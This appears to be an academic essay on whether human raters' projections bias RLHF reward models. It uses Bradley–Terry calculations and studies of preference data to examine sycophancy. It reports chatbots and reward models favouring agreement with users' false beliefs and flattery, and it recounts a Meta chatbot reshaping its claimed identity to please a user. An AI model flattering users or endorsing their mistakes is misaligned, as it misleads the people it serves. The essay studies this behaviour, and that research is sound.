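Black and Johanssen (2025), in *The Subject of AI*, discuss an exchange between the journalist Karen Attiah and Liv, a Meta chatbot whose replies described it as "black, queer and proud". Its replies to another user had given it Italian American roots. When Attiah asked about this, the chatbot responded that talking to her had made it reclaim its "actual identity". Black and Johanssen draw on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, whose ideas about language Holland thought outmoded. They describe ChatGPT's interface as a "canvas-like surface" on which users can enter anything, and they argue that developers and users both shape what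 a chatbot is.

The second of these ideas explains Liv better than the canvas does. A canvas is a good image for projection because it stays blank until somebody paints on it. But Attiah didn't have to imagine an identity for Liv, because the software supplied one and adjusted its story as she asked about it.

Expectations can shape a text in the same way. In the experiment with the mental health chatbot, what participants had heard about its motives also changed how they wrote to it. Someone who expects a caring listener may write more openly, and the model may then reply more warmly than it would to a suspicious user. *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) describes this kind of exchange as a loop in which a person writes a prompt from their own assumptions and experience, the model generates a continuation, and the person interprets it and perhaps revises the next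 prompt. After a few rounds, someone who began by projecting warmth onto the model may be reading replies that really are warm, and their rating of the last reply will be accurate.

Holland's theory is partly right about raters who judge replies to their own prompts, because they do see something of themselves in what they read. But if the prompt shaped the words, other people could see the same thing in them, so this isn't projection. The theory applies more directly to raters who judge replies to a stranger's prompt. Like Holland's students, they all read the same words, so a difference between them can't come from what each of them typed.

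### Whether there is an intention to misread

To say that a rater projects contempt onto a reply implies that the contempt isn't there. A reader who sees contempt in a bank manager's letter could be wrong about the manager's attitude, but it isn't obvious what would make a rater right or wrong to see contempt in a chatbot's reply.

In their 1982 essay "Against Theory", Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels held that what a text means is "simply identical to the author's intended meaning". In their best-known example, waves leave marks on a beach that look like a poem. Knapp and Michaels argued that if nobody meant the marks, they only resemble words. Katz (2023) concludes in *Presence in Language Learning Models* that, on this view, a language model's output isn't really text, and anyone who takes it to mean something is under a delusion.

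This view is too sweeping to be useful here, because it would make every rater wrong, whether they find contempt in the curt refusal, find respect in it, or merely take it to be a refusal. "You could lose your home" is good advice whether or not anybody meant it, and a user who took it as a warning would have understood it correctly. More importantly, if all raters are equally deluded, the word "projection" no longer distinguishes those who add something of their own from those who don't.

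Katz prefers a less demanding notion of intention, one that requires only that somebody produced the text to be read. His example is a student essay. The student's first aim is to complete the assignment and get a decent grade, so the essay's arguments show what the student thinks this teacher will consider strong. The teacher may learn a lot from the essay without finding out what the student believes.

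Katz is writing about students, but the description fits the output of a chatbot trained on ratings fairly well. Training made phrases such as "I can hear how worried you are" more likely because earlier raters had preferred replies that contained them. A rater who takes the phrase as a sign of care misunderstands where it came from, and so does a rater who takes it as a deliberate pretence, since pretending to care requires knowing that one does not.

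We can also judge a rater's reading without appealing to intention. In their 1946 essay "The Intentional Fallacy", which *The question of AI authorship* applies to machine text, W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work, and that critics should use public standards instead. For a chatbot's reply, the public standard would be how competent readers of English understand the words in that context. By this standard, a rater who finds contempt in a refusal that nearly everyone else finds polite has misread it, whether or not the model has a mind.

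This is probably the standard developers care about most, because their users are the public. But it complicates the argument about bias. If nearly everybody hears contempt in the curt refusal, then it publicly conveys contempt, and the raters who report it are correct. Under this standard, an individual rater can project, but a large majority of users can't be wrong about a reply's tone. Anyone who calls their shared reaction a distortion needs to name some other fact that it gets wrong.

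Whether a rater has read a response correctly could depend on a fact about the model. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes two camps in the dispute over whether language models have mental lives. Inflationists think that at least some everyday descriptions of models in terms of beliefs, desires and the like are warranted, while deflationists think that all of them are misplaced. If a rater literally believes that the model despises the user, deflationists would say the rater is always mistaken, while inflationists would say it depends on the model. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* treats whether models have mental lives as one of the central open questions in cognitive science, so nobody can yet use the answer to judge whether raters are right.

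Raters can be right about a more modest claim, that a model has a disposition to respond in a certain way. A model trained to be warm, for example, will tend to give warm replies to all sorts of prompts. Anyone can check this by giving the model more prompts, whatever they think about machine minds, so a rater who notices the disposition is detecting a fact about the model rather than projecting.

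Rettberg (2026), in *AI-generated podcasts*, gives a clear example of such a disposition. Google's NotebookLM turns documents into a conversation between two synthetic hosts. Rettberg uploaded Norwegian papers from a faculty board meeting, a Norwegian joke, a blog post in African American English and a chemistry textbook from 1817. The hosts were chatty, friendly and excited every time. She then generated twenty podcasts from a blank one-page PDF, and the hosts discussed that with enthusiasm too, as a puzzle, a conspiracy or a work of art. A listener who complains that the hosts would get excited about anything is therefore right.

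A listener could still read too much into the voice. In one of the podcasts about the blank page, a host describes the embarrassment of walking straight past a friend while absorbed in a phone. This never happened to anyone. A listener who pictures a slightly absent-minded person behind the voice has added that person themselves, even though they are right that the voice is friendly.

Like Holland, Rettberg looked for a constant pattern in varied behaviour. But Rettberg chose the inputs to test whether the pattern would persist, and a blank page is a severe test because nothing on it could have prompted the excitement. Holland never tested Saul's concern with authority in a comparable way. So there may currently be better evidence for stable traits in some AI systems than for identity themes in the people who rate them.

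Of the two refusals, one rater might mark down the reply with the line "I can hear how worried you are" because they sense that the model would produce it for anyone who mentioned money. Another might like the reply for the same reason, since it suggests that the next worried user will also get a kind answer. Both would be responding to a real trait but disagreeing about its value. The rater who finds contempt in the curt refusal is harder to assess. Its ten words could come from a model that is generally dismissive or from one that is just brief. The rater would need to see how the model turns down other requests to tell which, but the comparison shows them only one other reply.

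## When projection biases a reward model and when it is only noise

According to premise 4, raters' projections don't cancel out, so the reward model learns them. Whether they cancel depends partly on how many raters project what, and onto which replies. If we assume these details, we can calculate the scores that a reward model would learn from the raters' choices.

Take the curt refusal and the warm one again. Let g be the true gap between them (curt minus warm), meaning the gap that a reward model would learn if raters projected nothing. Each rater i also has a shift, s_i, for whatever that rater projects. A rater who finds contempt in the curt refusal has a shift of −1, one who finds respect there has a shift of +1, and one who projects nothing has a shift of 0. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives

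P_i(curt chosen) = σ(g + s_i)

The training data doesn't include s_i, so with enough comparisons the reward model fits the average of these probabilities across all raters. If that average is p, the learned gap is σ⁻¹(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

Differences in how people use a rating scale cancel when a rater compares two replies. General harshness, for example, lowers both scores equally. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) studied 1,394 people who had scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100 for a public dataset called PRISM. Giving each person their own baseline and scale reduced the error in predicting their scores by 8.6%, compared with a shared baseline and scale, but the model picked the right reply from a pair 68% of the time either way. Age, region, education, politics and fluency in English had no reliable link to these personal differences, and gender explained under 2% of the variation in baselines. This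 fits Holland's view that people who match on such traits can still respond very differently, although these differences are only in how people use a scale.

### When raters project in opposite directions

Suppose half the raters find contempt in the curt refusal and half find respect. If the two refusals are really equally good, 27% of the first group and 73% of the second choose the curt one. The average is 50%, so the reward model learns a gap of 0, which is correct.

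Now suppose the curt refusal is really better by 1 point. For raters who find contempt in it, the projection wipes out this lead, and they choose it 50% of the time. For those who find respect, the gap grows to 2 and they choose it 88% of the time. The average is 69%, which gives a learned gap of about 0.80. The reward model still ranks the curt refusal first but understates its lead, and stronger projection makes the understatement worse:

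| Shifts (equally common) | Average preference for the better reply | Learned gap (true gap 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 1.00 |
| +1 and −1 | 69% | 0.80 |
| +2 and −2 | 61% | 0.45 |
| +3 and −3 | 55% | 0.20 |

The curt refusal is the better reply, and it wins more than half the comparisons however strong the projection gets. For every rater with a shift of s there is another with a shift of −s, and their chances of choosing the refusal are σ(g + s) and σ(g − s). These add up to more than 1 whenever g is above 0, so the two raters' average chance of choosing it is more than half.

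Collecting more ratings wouldn't restore the lost part of the gap. Medical statisticians call this effect noncollapsibility, which *Making apples from oranges* illustrates with an imaginary trial. The treatment multiplies every patient's odds of an outcome by 10, but the patients differ greatly in how likely that outcome was to begin with. An analyst who ignores those differences will find that the treatment multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, even if the trial is perfectly randomised and infinitely large.

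These calculations assume that a reward model can give each reply whatever score fits best. In practice it has to score every reply with the same parameters, so some scores may fit less well. In *Diverging Preferences*, their study of why raters disagree, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every individual rating. The models favoured one reply about as decisively when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed, probably because a model learns to favour features, such as length, that win in most pairs, and still favours them where raters are split. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a more extreme result, in which a sufficiently restricted reward model ranks two replies the wrong way round even though every rater agreed about them. So the guarantee against reversal, which holds for an ideal reward model, could fail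 for a real one.

### When many raters project the same way

Suppose instead that the two refusals are equally good, but 60% of raters read contempt into the curt one and the other 40% project nothing. The first group chooses the curt refusal 27% of the time and the second group chooses it 50% of the time, so the curt refusal wins 36% of comparisons overall. The learned gap is about −0.57. More ratings from the same population would only make this wrong estimate more precise.

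Shared projection can also reverse a ranking. Even if the curt refusal were really half a point better, it would win just under 48% of comparisons, and the reward model would score it below the warm one.

The chatbot is then trained on these scores. If training reaches the optimum of an objective with drift penalty β, it multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(gap/β). With a gap of −0.57 and a penalty of 0.5, the odds of the curt refusal over the warm one fall to about a third of their starting value. A chatbot that initially wrote the two refusals equally often would now write the curt one 24% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1, it would write about one curt refusal for every 300 warm ones. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow in this way.

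Projections bias this pair whenever they don't balance, even if fewer than 60% of raters project contempt or some raters project respect. If only 10% of raters found contempt and nobody found respect, the learned gap would be −0.09, and the curt refusal's odds would fall by 17%. If 60% found contempt and the 40% who projected nothing had found respect instead, the gap would be −0.19 and the odds would fall by 31%.

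Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a similar model for their hypothesis that raters under strain come to prefer unconditional validation. If strained raters produce a fraction f of the ratings, and strain raises their chance of choosing the validating reply by δ, the average preference for that reply rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47. That adds 0.12 to the learned gap, which raises the validating reply's odds by 27% when the drift penalty is 0.5.

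This average shift remains even if the raters are statistically independent. A thousand people who have never met can all misread a phrase in the same way, and combining their choices won't correct the error.

Correlation between raters makes a dataset less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard survey formula in which the effective sample size is the number of raters divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. For 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent people.

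The 3-point shift stays the same size but becomes much harder to detect with fewer independent raters. With 1,000, the standard error of a 50% preference is 1.6 points, so the shift would barely be detectable. With 48, the standard error is 7.2 points, and the shift would be indistinguishable from noise.

All of these parameters are illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters or directly estimated f or δ. The 60% in the example of the curt refusal is also hypothetical, and it lowers the average preference by 14 points, more than four times the largest shift that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use.

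If the effective sample is small, purely personal projections could also produce a bias by chance. Suppose 48 independent raters are each as likely to find respect in the curt refusal as contempt. About one time in five, at least 29 of them will lean the same way, a split of roughly 60–40 or wider. With 1,000 independent raters, a split that wide would almost never happen. Holland's identity themes could therefore contribute to a slant in one company's reward model, but his theory wouldn't predict its direction, and the next group of raters might lean the other way.

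### When only some replies invite projection

Projections that balance out may still do harm, because people probably project more onto some replies than others. A ten-word refusal leaves the writer's attitude more open to interpretation than a neutral explanation of the risks of a loan does. If projections shrank every gap by the same proportion, the developer could compensate with a smaller drift penalty.

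Suppose raters see five replies to the loan request and compare every pair equally often. Without projection, the curt refusal would score 1, a refusal that neutrally explains the danger would score 0.5, and three poor replies that get the risks wrong would each score −1. Raters project only onto the curt refusal. Half add 2 points to its score and half subtract 2.

| | Wins against each poor reply | Wins against the other refusal | Average over all four opponents |
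|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 74% | 55% | 69% |
| Neutral refusal | 82% | 45% | 72% |

The curt refusal is the better reply and wins direct comparisons with the neutral one, but the reward model scores the neutral one higher by about 0.12. Without projection, the curt refusal would have won 88% of its comparisons with each poor reply. With projection, half the raters like it more, but they were already very likely to choose it over a poor reply, so its win rate among them rises by only about 10 percentage points. The other half become indifferent between it and a poor reply, so its win rate among them falls by 38 points.

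The reward model ranks the replies this way because Bradley–Terry training orders them by their average win rate. If a reply wins more of its comparisons than the model predicts, raising its score improves the fit, so at the best fit every reply's predicted average win rate matches its actual average win rate. Replies with higher scores also have higher predicted average win rates, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

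Voting theorists call this average a Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that preference learning follows the Borda count when there is hidden context. They define hidden context as anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Their examples include a rater's identity, irrational judgments, and instructions that different raters follow differently. A rater's projection also fits this definition.

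They also proved that the learned ranking matches the order of average utilities if hidden context adds random variation to every reply independently, from the same distribution, and that distribution does not have an unusual shape. The example of the five replies breaks this condition because only one reply attracts projection.

Their own test of unequal variation used options numbered from 0 to 1, with a hidden coin flip for each comparison. An option below 0.8 is always worth its own number. An option at or above 0.8 is worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on the coin. Every option is therefore worth its own number on average, so the options with the highest numbers are best. But an option just below 0.8 wins about 90% of its comparisons, while one just above wins about 45%. The reward model followed these win rates closely and put the best options near the middle of the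 ranking.

Balanced projection moves an ambiguous reply towards the middle, which hurts a good reply and helps a bad one. If the three poor replies had been excellent, with scores of 3, projection would have raised the curt refusal's win rate against each of them from 12% to 26%.

The result also depends on how many poor replies are in the list. With only one, the curt refusal would have stayed ahead, averaging 65% to the neutral refusal's 63%. The three poor replies might be paraphrases of a single answer, which a developer could easily get by sampling the same model several times. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-copies as a known weakness of the Borda rule that standard reward models share.

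They also say that the Borda rule favours replies that nearly everyone finds acceptable over replies that divide people. If ambiguous replies attract the most personal projection, reward models would push chatbots towards bland wording even though raters project in opposite ways. This is the strongest argument that Holland's kind of projection could cause a systematic bias without raters sharing any tendency. If users are divided in the same way, though, the neutral refusal may suit them better too.

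Many developers take a majority vote among several raters before training, which changes the ranking rule again. Halpern and colleagues note that the reward model then ranks replies by how many head-to-head votes they win. In the five-reply example, this returns the curt refusal to first place, because it narrowly beats the neutral refusal and easily beats the rest. But majority voting worsens the bias from shared projection. When 60% of raters find contempt in the curt refusal and 64% of choices go against it, a large enough panel will almost always vote for the warm one, and the data will show no disagreement.

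### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which reply someone preferred but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Because most of the feedback favors replies without this information, the chatbot learns to leave it out, and the few students who badly need it lose far more than the others gain.

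This limits the influence of any one rater's projection. If two refusals are equally good, a rater with a shift of −3 chooses the curt one 5% of the time, and a rater with a shift of −10 almost never chooses it. An overwhelming personal reaction, the kind that interests psychoanalysts, therefore has barely more effect than a fairly strong dislike, and a mild reaction in most raters can easily outweigh it.

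Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this missing information could reduce users' average utility. In their model, each user makes Bradley–Terry choices based on their own utilities, but the developer fits one reward model to all the choices, as if a single "mythical" user had made them. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy.

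In a simple bad case, a small group values one reply highly and the others not at all. Everyone else values the other replies very slightly and that one not at all. If the groups are the right sizes, every comparison splits 50–50, and the small group's preferred reply looks no different from the rest, even with unlimited data.

The size of the loss depends on how closely users' choices follow their utilities. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a user chooses a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 more than 99% of the time. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5. Without a drift penalty, RLHF's distortion can be higher than that but is at most about 6.4. With a limit on drift, it can be far higher, particularly if the developer collects comparisons on a mix of replies very different from what the chatbot normally writes. These are worst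 cases over all possible populations, so they don't measure how much an actual chatbot loses.

Gölz and colleagues also show that a method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It trains the chatbot directly on which replies people would prefer to which others, without first scoring each reply. But the guarantee is measured against the average of what users want, whatever their reasons. If most raters dislike the curt refusal because they mistakenly find contempt in it, even a perfect method of combining their preferences would count that dislike. A better method could keep an ambiguous reply from being unfairly penalized, but it can't correct a misreading that most people share.

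### From a biased score to a changed chatbot

A bias in the scores may or may not change what a chatbot writes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse when it does. Their main interest is in replies that agree with a user's false belief, but their first theorem applies to any behaviour. Let g(y) be 1 if a reply y shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. With β as the drift penalty,

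change in how often the behaviour occurs = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

where the covariance and the average are both over replies from the starting model. The covariance is positive if replies with the behaviour tend to have higher weights, e^(r/β), than replies without it. In that case training makes the behaviour more common.

The curt refusal with a learned gap of −0.57 can serve as a check. Suppose the starting model writes curt and warm refusals equally often, with scores of −0.57 and 0 and a penalty of 0.5. Their weights are 0.32 and 1, which average 0.66. The covariance between curtness and weight is −0.17. Dividing by 0.66 gives −0.26, so the share of curt refusals falls from 50% to 24%, as before.

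The effect also depends on how often the starting model wrote curt refusals. If it had written them only 1% of the time, the same scores would reduce that to about 0.3%, a change hardly anyone would notice. A projection that many raters share has its largest effect when the starting model often produces both the responses they favor and the ones they mark down.

When training changes the chatbot only slightly, the theorem reduces to a simpler test of the mean reward gap. The behaviour becomes more common if replies that show it score higher on average than replies that don't. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to raters' choices on mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They convert the agreeing reply's win rate in each pair to log-odds and average the results. If the Bradley–Terry model fits raters' preferences exactly, this average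 equals the mean reward gap. They found positive gaps on roughly 30–40% of the prompts they tested.

Agreeing replies can have a lower average score than corrections even when raters usually prefer them. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies each win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the tenth wins only 1%, perhaps because it endorses something dangerous. Agreeing replies then win 54% of comparisons overall. But scores are in log-odds, where a 60% win rate is +0.41 and a 1% win rate is −4.60, so agreeing replies average −0.09 relative to corrections.

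Harder training can reverse the direction again. In the same example, suppose the starting model agrees with the user half the time. A heavy drift penalty, such as 20, makes agreement very slightly less common. With a penalty of 0.5, which lets training change the model more, agreement rises to 67%. The chatbot can stop writing the dangerous replies and write more of the other agreeing ones, which all score above the corrections. So even if someone showed that most raters find contempt in most curt refusals, they would still need to look at the whole range of scores before predicting what a chatbot will do.

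Projection also makes the Bradley–Terry model less likely to fit exactly, because a mixture of people with different shifts generally doesn't behave like one person. Shapira and colleagues prove that the raters' average tilt still determines the direction of the mean reward gap if the tilt is large enough compared with the model's error. For example, if all the win rates lie between 10% and 90% and the model is wrong by 2 points on average, a tilt above 0.22 is enough. A tilt of 0.57 is well above that threshold, while the 0.12 from the illustration of strained raters is below it but could still have the expected effect.

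### Whether Holland's theory predicts a shared shift

We can split each rater's shift into two parts:

s_i = m + d_i

Here m is the average shift across all raters, and d_i is how far rater i departs from it. Holland's identity themes are mainly about d_i and give no reason to expect a non-zero m. The bias claim requires a non-zero m, unless the bias comes from chance variation in a small group of raters or from the penalty on ambiguous replies.

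Knowing how common a theme is among raters would not tell us the sign of m, let alone its size. Holland's defenders could argue that some themes are more common than others, and that if most raters fear being controlled, perhaps most of them will recoil from a curt refusal. But Holland thought all three viewers in his film study had this fear, and they handled it in different ways. A rater who fears control might instead admire a refusal that sets a clear limit.

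Other explanations, none of which requires a lifelong personal theme, do predict a direction. Most raters would shift the same way if they shared a convention that curtness signals contempt (a code, in Holland's later model) or a strategy of the kind Fish described. Social projection would have the same effect if most raters would have helped with the loan. A vendor could also train its raters to look for a dismissive tone.

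Even a shared shift biases a reward model only if it differs from what the model should predict. If the developer wants to predict users' reactions, and 60% of users also find contempt in the curt refusal, then a learned gap of −0.57 is correct. If only 40% of users do, the correct gap is −0.37 and the bias is the excess of 0.20. Bias is therefore more likely to come from things that set raters apart from users, such as their training, their working conditions, or where the vendor recruits.

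Personal differences could still produce a shared bias if raters write their own prompts. Suppose half the raters think borrowing against a house to buy cryptocurrency is reasonable, half think it is reckless, and each adds 1 point to any reply that matches their own view. If they all judge replies to the same neutral question from a stranger, their preferences cancel out. But if each rater writes a prompt that reveals their own view, the reply that agrees with the prompt wins 73% of the time, whichever view that is. The reward model then learns to score agreement with the user 1 point higher, even though the raters disagree about the loan.

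Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that this arrangement, author-coupled labelling, produces more sycophantic models than having other people judge the replies. If they are right, identity themes could have the same effect, since a rater's prompts might express concerns the rater also wants the reply to satisfy. The reward model would then learn to favour replies that suit whoever wrote the prompt. But ordinary opinions about cryptocurrency would also produce this bias, so finding it wouldn't be evidence for Holland's theory in particular.

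## What preference data and reward models show

In preference data, raters favour certain kinds of reply, and the most studied of these preferences is for replies that agree with the user. Projection need not be the cause. Raters may like a certain style, they may be hurrying, or the reply they favour may be better.

### Whether raters reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early analysis. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of raters' choices. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which matched the user's beliefs. A regression using these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices on unseen pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

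A single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points, with everything else equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness helped too. Even a six-point advantage can matter in training. If a reply wins 56% of otherwise even comparisons, its learned reward is 0.24 higher than the other reply's. With a drift penalty of 0.5, training to the optimum would raise its odds relative to the other reply by about 62%.

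Users are often right, though, and then a good reply agrees with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate this justified agreement from flattery. They used an AI grader to score each reply from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation) and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set of 299 replies, the grader matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

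They applied it to three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare two chatbots' answers; and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The last column leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, when the replies differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
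| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for agreeable replies probably exists in large part because those replies were better. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable reply won about 14 points more often than it lost in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The preference is harder to explain this way when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the more agreeable reply was ahead by 23 points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF, and behind by 2 in Community Alignment.

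Haste doesn't explain these differences well, because raters who choose at random favour neither side. To produce the differences, hurried raters would have to use agreement as a shortcut for judging quality, and it isn't clear why they would do so in one dataset and not in another.

A more suggestive result is that the preference for validation was stronger when the user's message showed little openness to disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, the person who writes the message also votes, so people who have made up their minds seem to be rewarding replies that side with them. Social projection would produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary dislike of being contradicted.

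### How reward models score agreement

Shapira and colleagues studied what reward models have learned from data like these. They took factual questions from the benchmarks TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a mistaken user. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In the other, the model has already answered, and the user objects, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

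For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Several public reward models then scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The share was slightly larger when the user objected to a previous answer, and similar across different kinds of reward model.

To check that the reward model's scores matter, Shapira and colleagues had a chatbot write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the chosen response more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model tended to score agreement higher, and less likely on the other prompts.

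This is good evidence that reward models can push chatbots towards agreeing with mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about raters, because a reward model may be unable to distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. A model that couldn't do so, and didn't favour agreement, would still score the agreeing response higher on about half the prompts. If it identified the correct response on 30% of prompts and was at chance on the rest, it would score the agreeing response higher on 35%, in the middle of the range that Shapira and colleagues found. The slight increase when the user pushes back is some evidence that the user's stance also matters.

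### The user's view or the rater's own

Shapira and colleagues distinguish two reasons why raters might prefer a reply that agrees with a mistaken user. Raters may like replies that support the user, even when they know the user is wrong, perhaps because such replies seem kinder or save the user embarrassment. Or they may favour whichever reply matches their own belief, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. Self-agreement leads raters to prefer the reply that agrees with the user only when they have made the same mistake.

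It therefore matters whether users or strangers do the rating. Suppose a user asks about a misconception that they and 30% of people hold. One reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If raters choose the reply that supports the user 73% of the time, the agreeing reply wins 73% of comparisons whoever the raters are. If raters instead choose the reply that matches their own belief 73% of the time, the agreeing reply wins 73% when the user rates but 41% when strangers do, because only 30% of strangers share the misconception. If 80% of people held it, the agreeing reply would win 64% among strangers. That is closer to 73%, so rare misconceptions are better for telling the two explanations apart.

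This reasoning underlies the conjecture that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic models. Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture, though doing so would also be the nearest available check on whether raters reward replies for reflecting the raters themselves.

Half of the necessary data already exists, because voters in Chatbot Arena and participants in Community Alignment and PRISM rate replies to prompts they wrote themselves. PRISM drew about 1,500 people from 75 countries. A researcher could show the same pairs of replies to people who didn't write the prompts and see whether the preference for agreement shrinks.

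The evidence so far is weak and conflicting. Community Alignment's raters started their own conversations and still showed almost no preference for agreement, so author coupling alone can't produce one. But all four replies in each comparison came from a single model instructed to express diverse values, so they may have differed too little in agreeableness for raters to show a preference.

By contrast, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, generated opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and asked people to judge replies to them. These people had no stake in the questions and chose the more sycophantic reply only about half the time, which fits the conjecture. However, the sycophancy was sometimes crude ("You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"), and people might dislike it just as much in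 a reply to their own question.

Self-agreement doesn't have to involve projection. A rater who thinks borrowing against a house is sensible may choose the reply that says so because they believe it is true. If social projection were involved, the rater would also see a reply that shares their view as neutral and one that disputes it as taking a side. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Social projection would predict this effect, which concerns how people perceive the model as well as what they prefer. But anyone who is confident of being right has a reason, even without projection, to think a source that disagrees is biased.

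### Bias that raters may not have caused

In the same study, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how far preference models' choices differ from those of the people they are supposed to imitate. They had a language model rewrite replies to add one feature at a time: extra length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of replies, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of reward models and AI judges.

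The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the reward models did worse on jargon and vagueness. Reward models tended to favour replies with more of a feature (average correlation +0.36), while people slightly disfavoured them (−0.12).

The training data contained weak forms of some of these preferences. When only one of two replies used jargon, raters had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5%. A reward model may turn a weak preference for jargon into a strong one because jargon is easy to detect and tends to accompany things raters did want, such as expertise. So if a reward model scores curt refusals low, we can't infer that raters found contempt in them, or even that they disliked curtness much.

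Sycophancy was an exception for the reward models, which favoured it about as often as people did. AI judges chose the sycophantic reply 75–85% of the time, so replacing human raters with AI judges could make this bias worse.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports a similar ordering. In one dataset, two experts, two non-experts and an AI model judged each of 10,000 comparisons. All three groups favored the same traits in responses, but the experts did so least strongly and the AI most strongly. If personalities formed in childhood produced these preferences, we wouldn't expect them to be strongest in an AI. The AI could have learned them from earlier raters, but preferences it can learn so easily are more likely to be shared conventions than private fantasies.

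*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to blaming raters. The study covered three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The researchers used three sycophancy tests to compare each model before and after preference training. In all nine comparisons, the model trained only on example answers was already at least 92% as sycophantic as the one that also had preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

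Some of the behaviour appeared even before the developers had taught the models to answer questions. At that stage, the models dropped a correct answer under pressure 59–78% of the time. No rater had been involved yet, so the behaviour probably came from the human writing from which the models learned to predict text.

These results make it hard to treat raters as the main cause of sycophancy, at least in small open models. They are weaker evidence about how human raters affect commercial chatbots, because open projects often get their comparisons from AI judges. The example answers may also come from other preference-trained chatbots, so raters' tastes could still influence the models indirectly. Shapira and colleagues also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before, so the size of the effect probably depends on how the model is trained.

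The instructions given to an AI judge can also affect how often a model agrees inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against an AI judge whose scoring criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with criteria that played those values down. The developers of a commercial model could cause the same problem without human raters.

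### Warm and human-like replies

In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) found that raters in five preference datasets preferred replies that sound less human. A simple projection account would predict the opposite, because raters who imagine a caring person behind a reply and reward it for the care should prefer replies that sound human.

Their measure uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how likely a text is to follow "he said" or "she said" as opposed to "it said":

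human-likeness = log [P(he or she said the text) / P(it said the text)]

On the scale for human-likeness, "Hello!" gets a positive score and computer code a negative one. In every dataset, the replies raters chose were less human-like on average than the ones they rejected. They were also less warm and more socially distant. The difference was largest in PRISM, at about 4%. Greetings were the only topic in PRISM where the chosen replies scored higher, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

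Differences in quality probably explain some of this. Many of the comparisons are between a strong model and a weak one, and the weak models made human-sounding mistakes. When asked "how old are you?", one replied that it was 30, and the rater reasonably preferred another model's reply that it was an AI. Also, an AI made the judgments in UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets.

Cheng and colleagues trained a model to sound less human and compared its responses with the original model's on 500 prompts, with three people judging each pair. The raters preferred the less human version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference too small to show which they preferred overall. So people don't seem to have a strong preference either way when the two models are otherwise similar.

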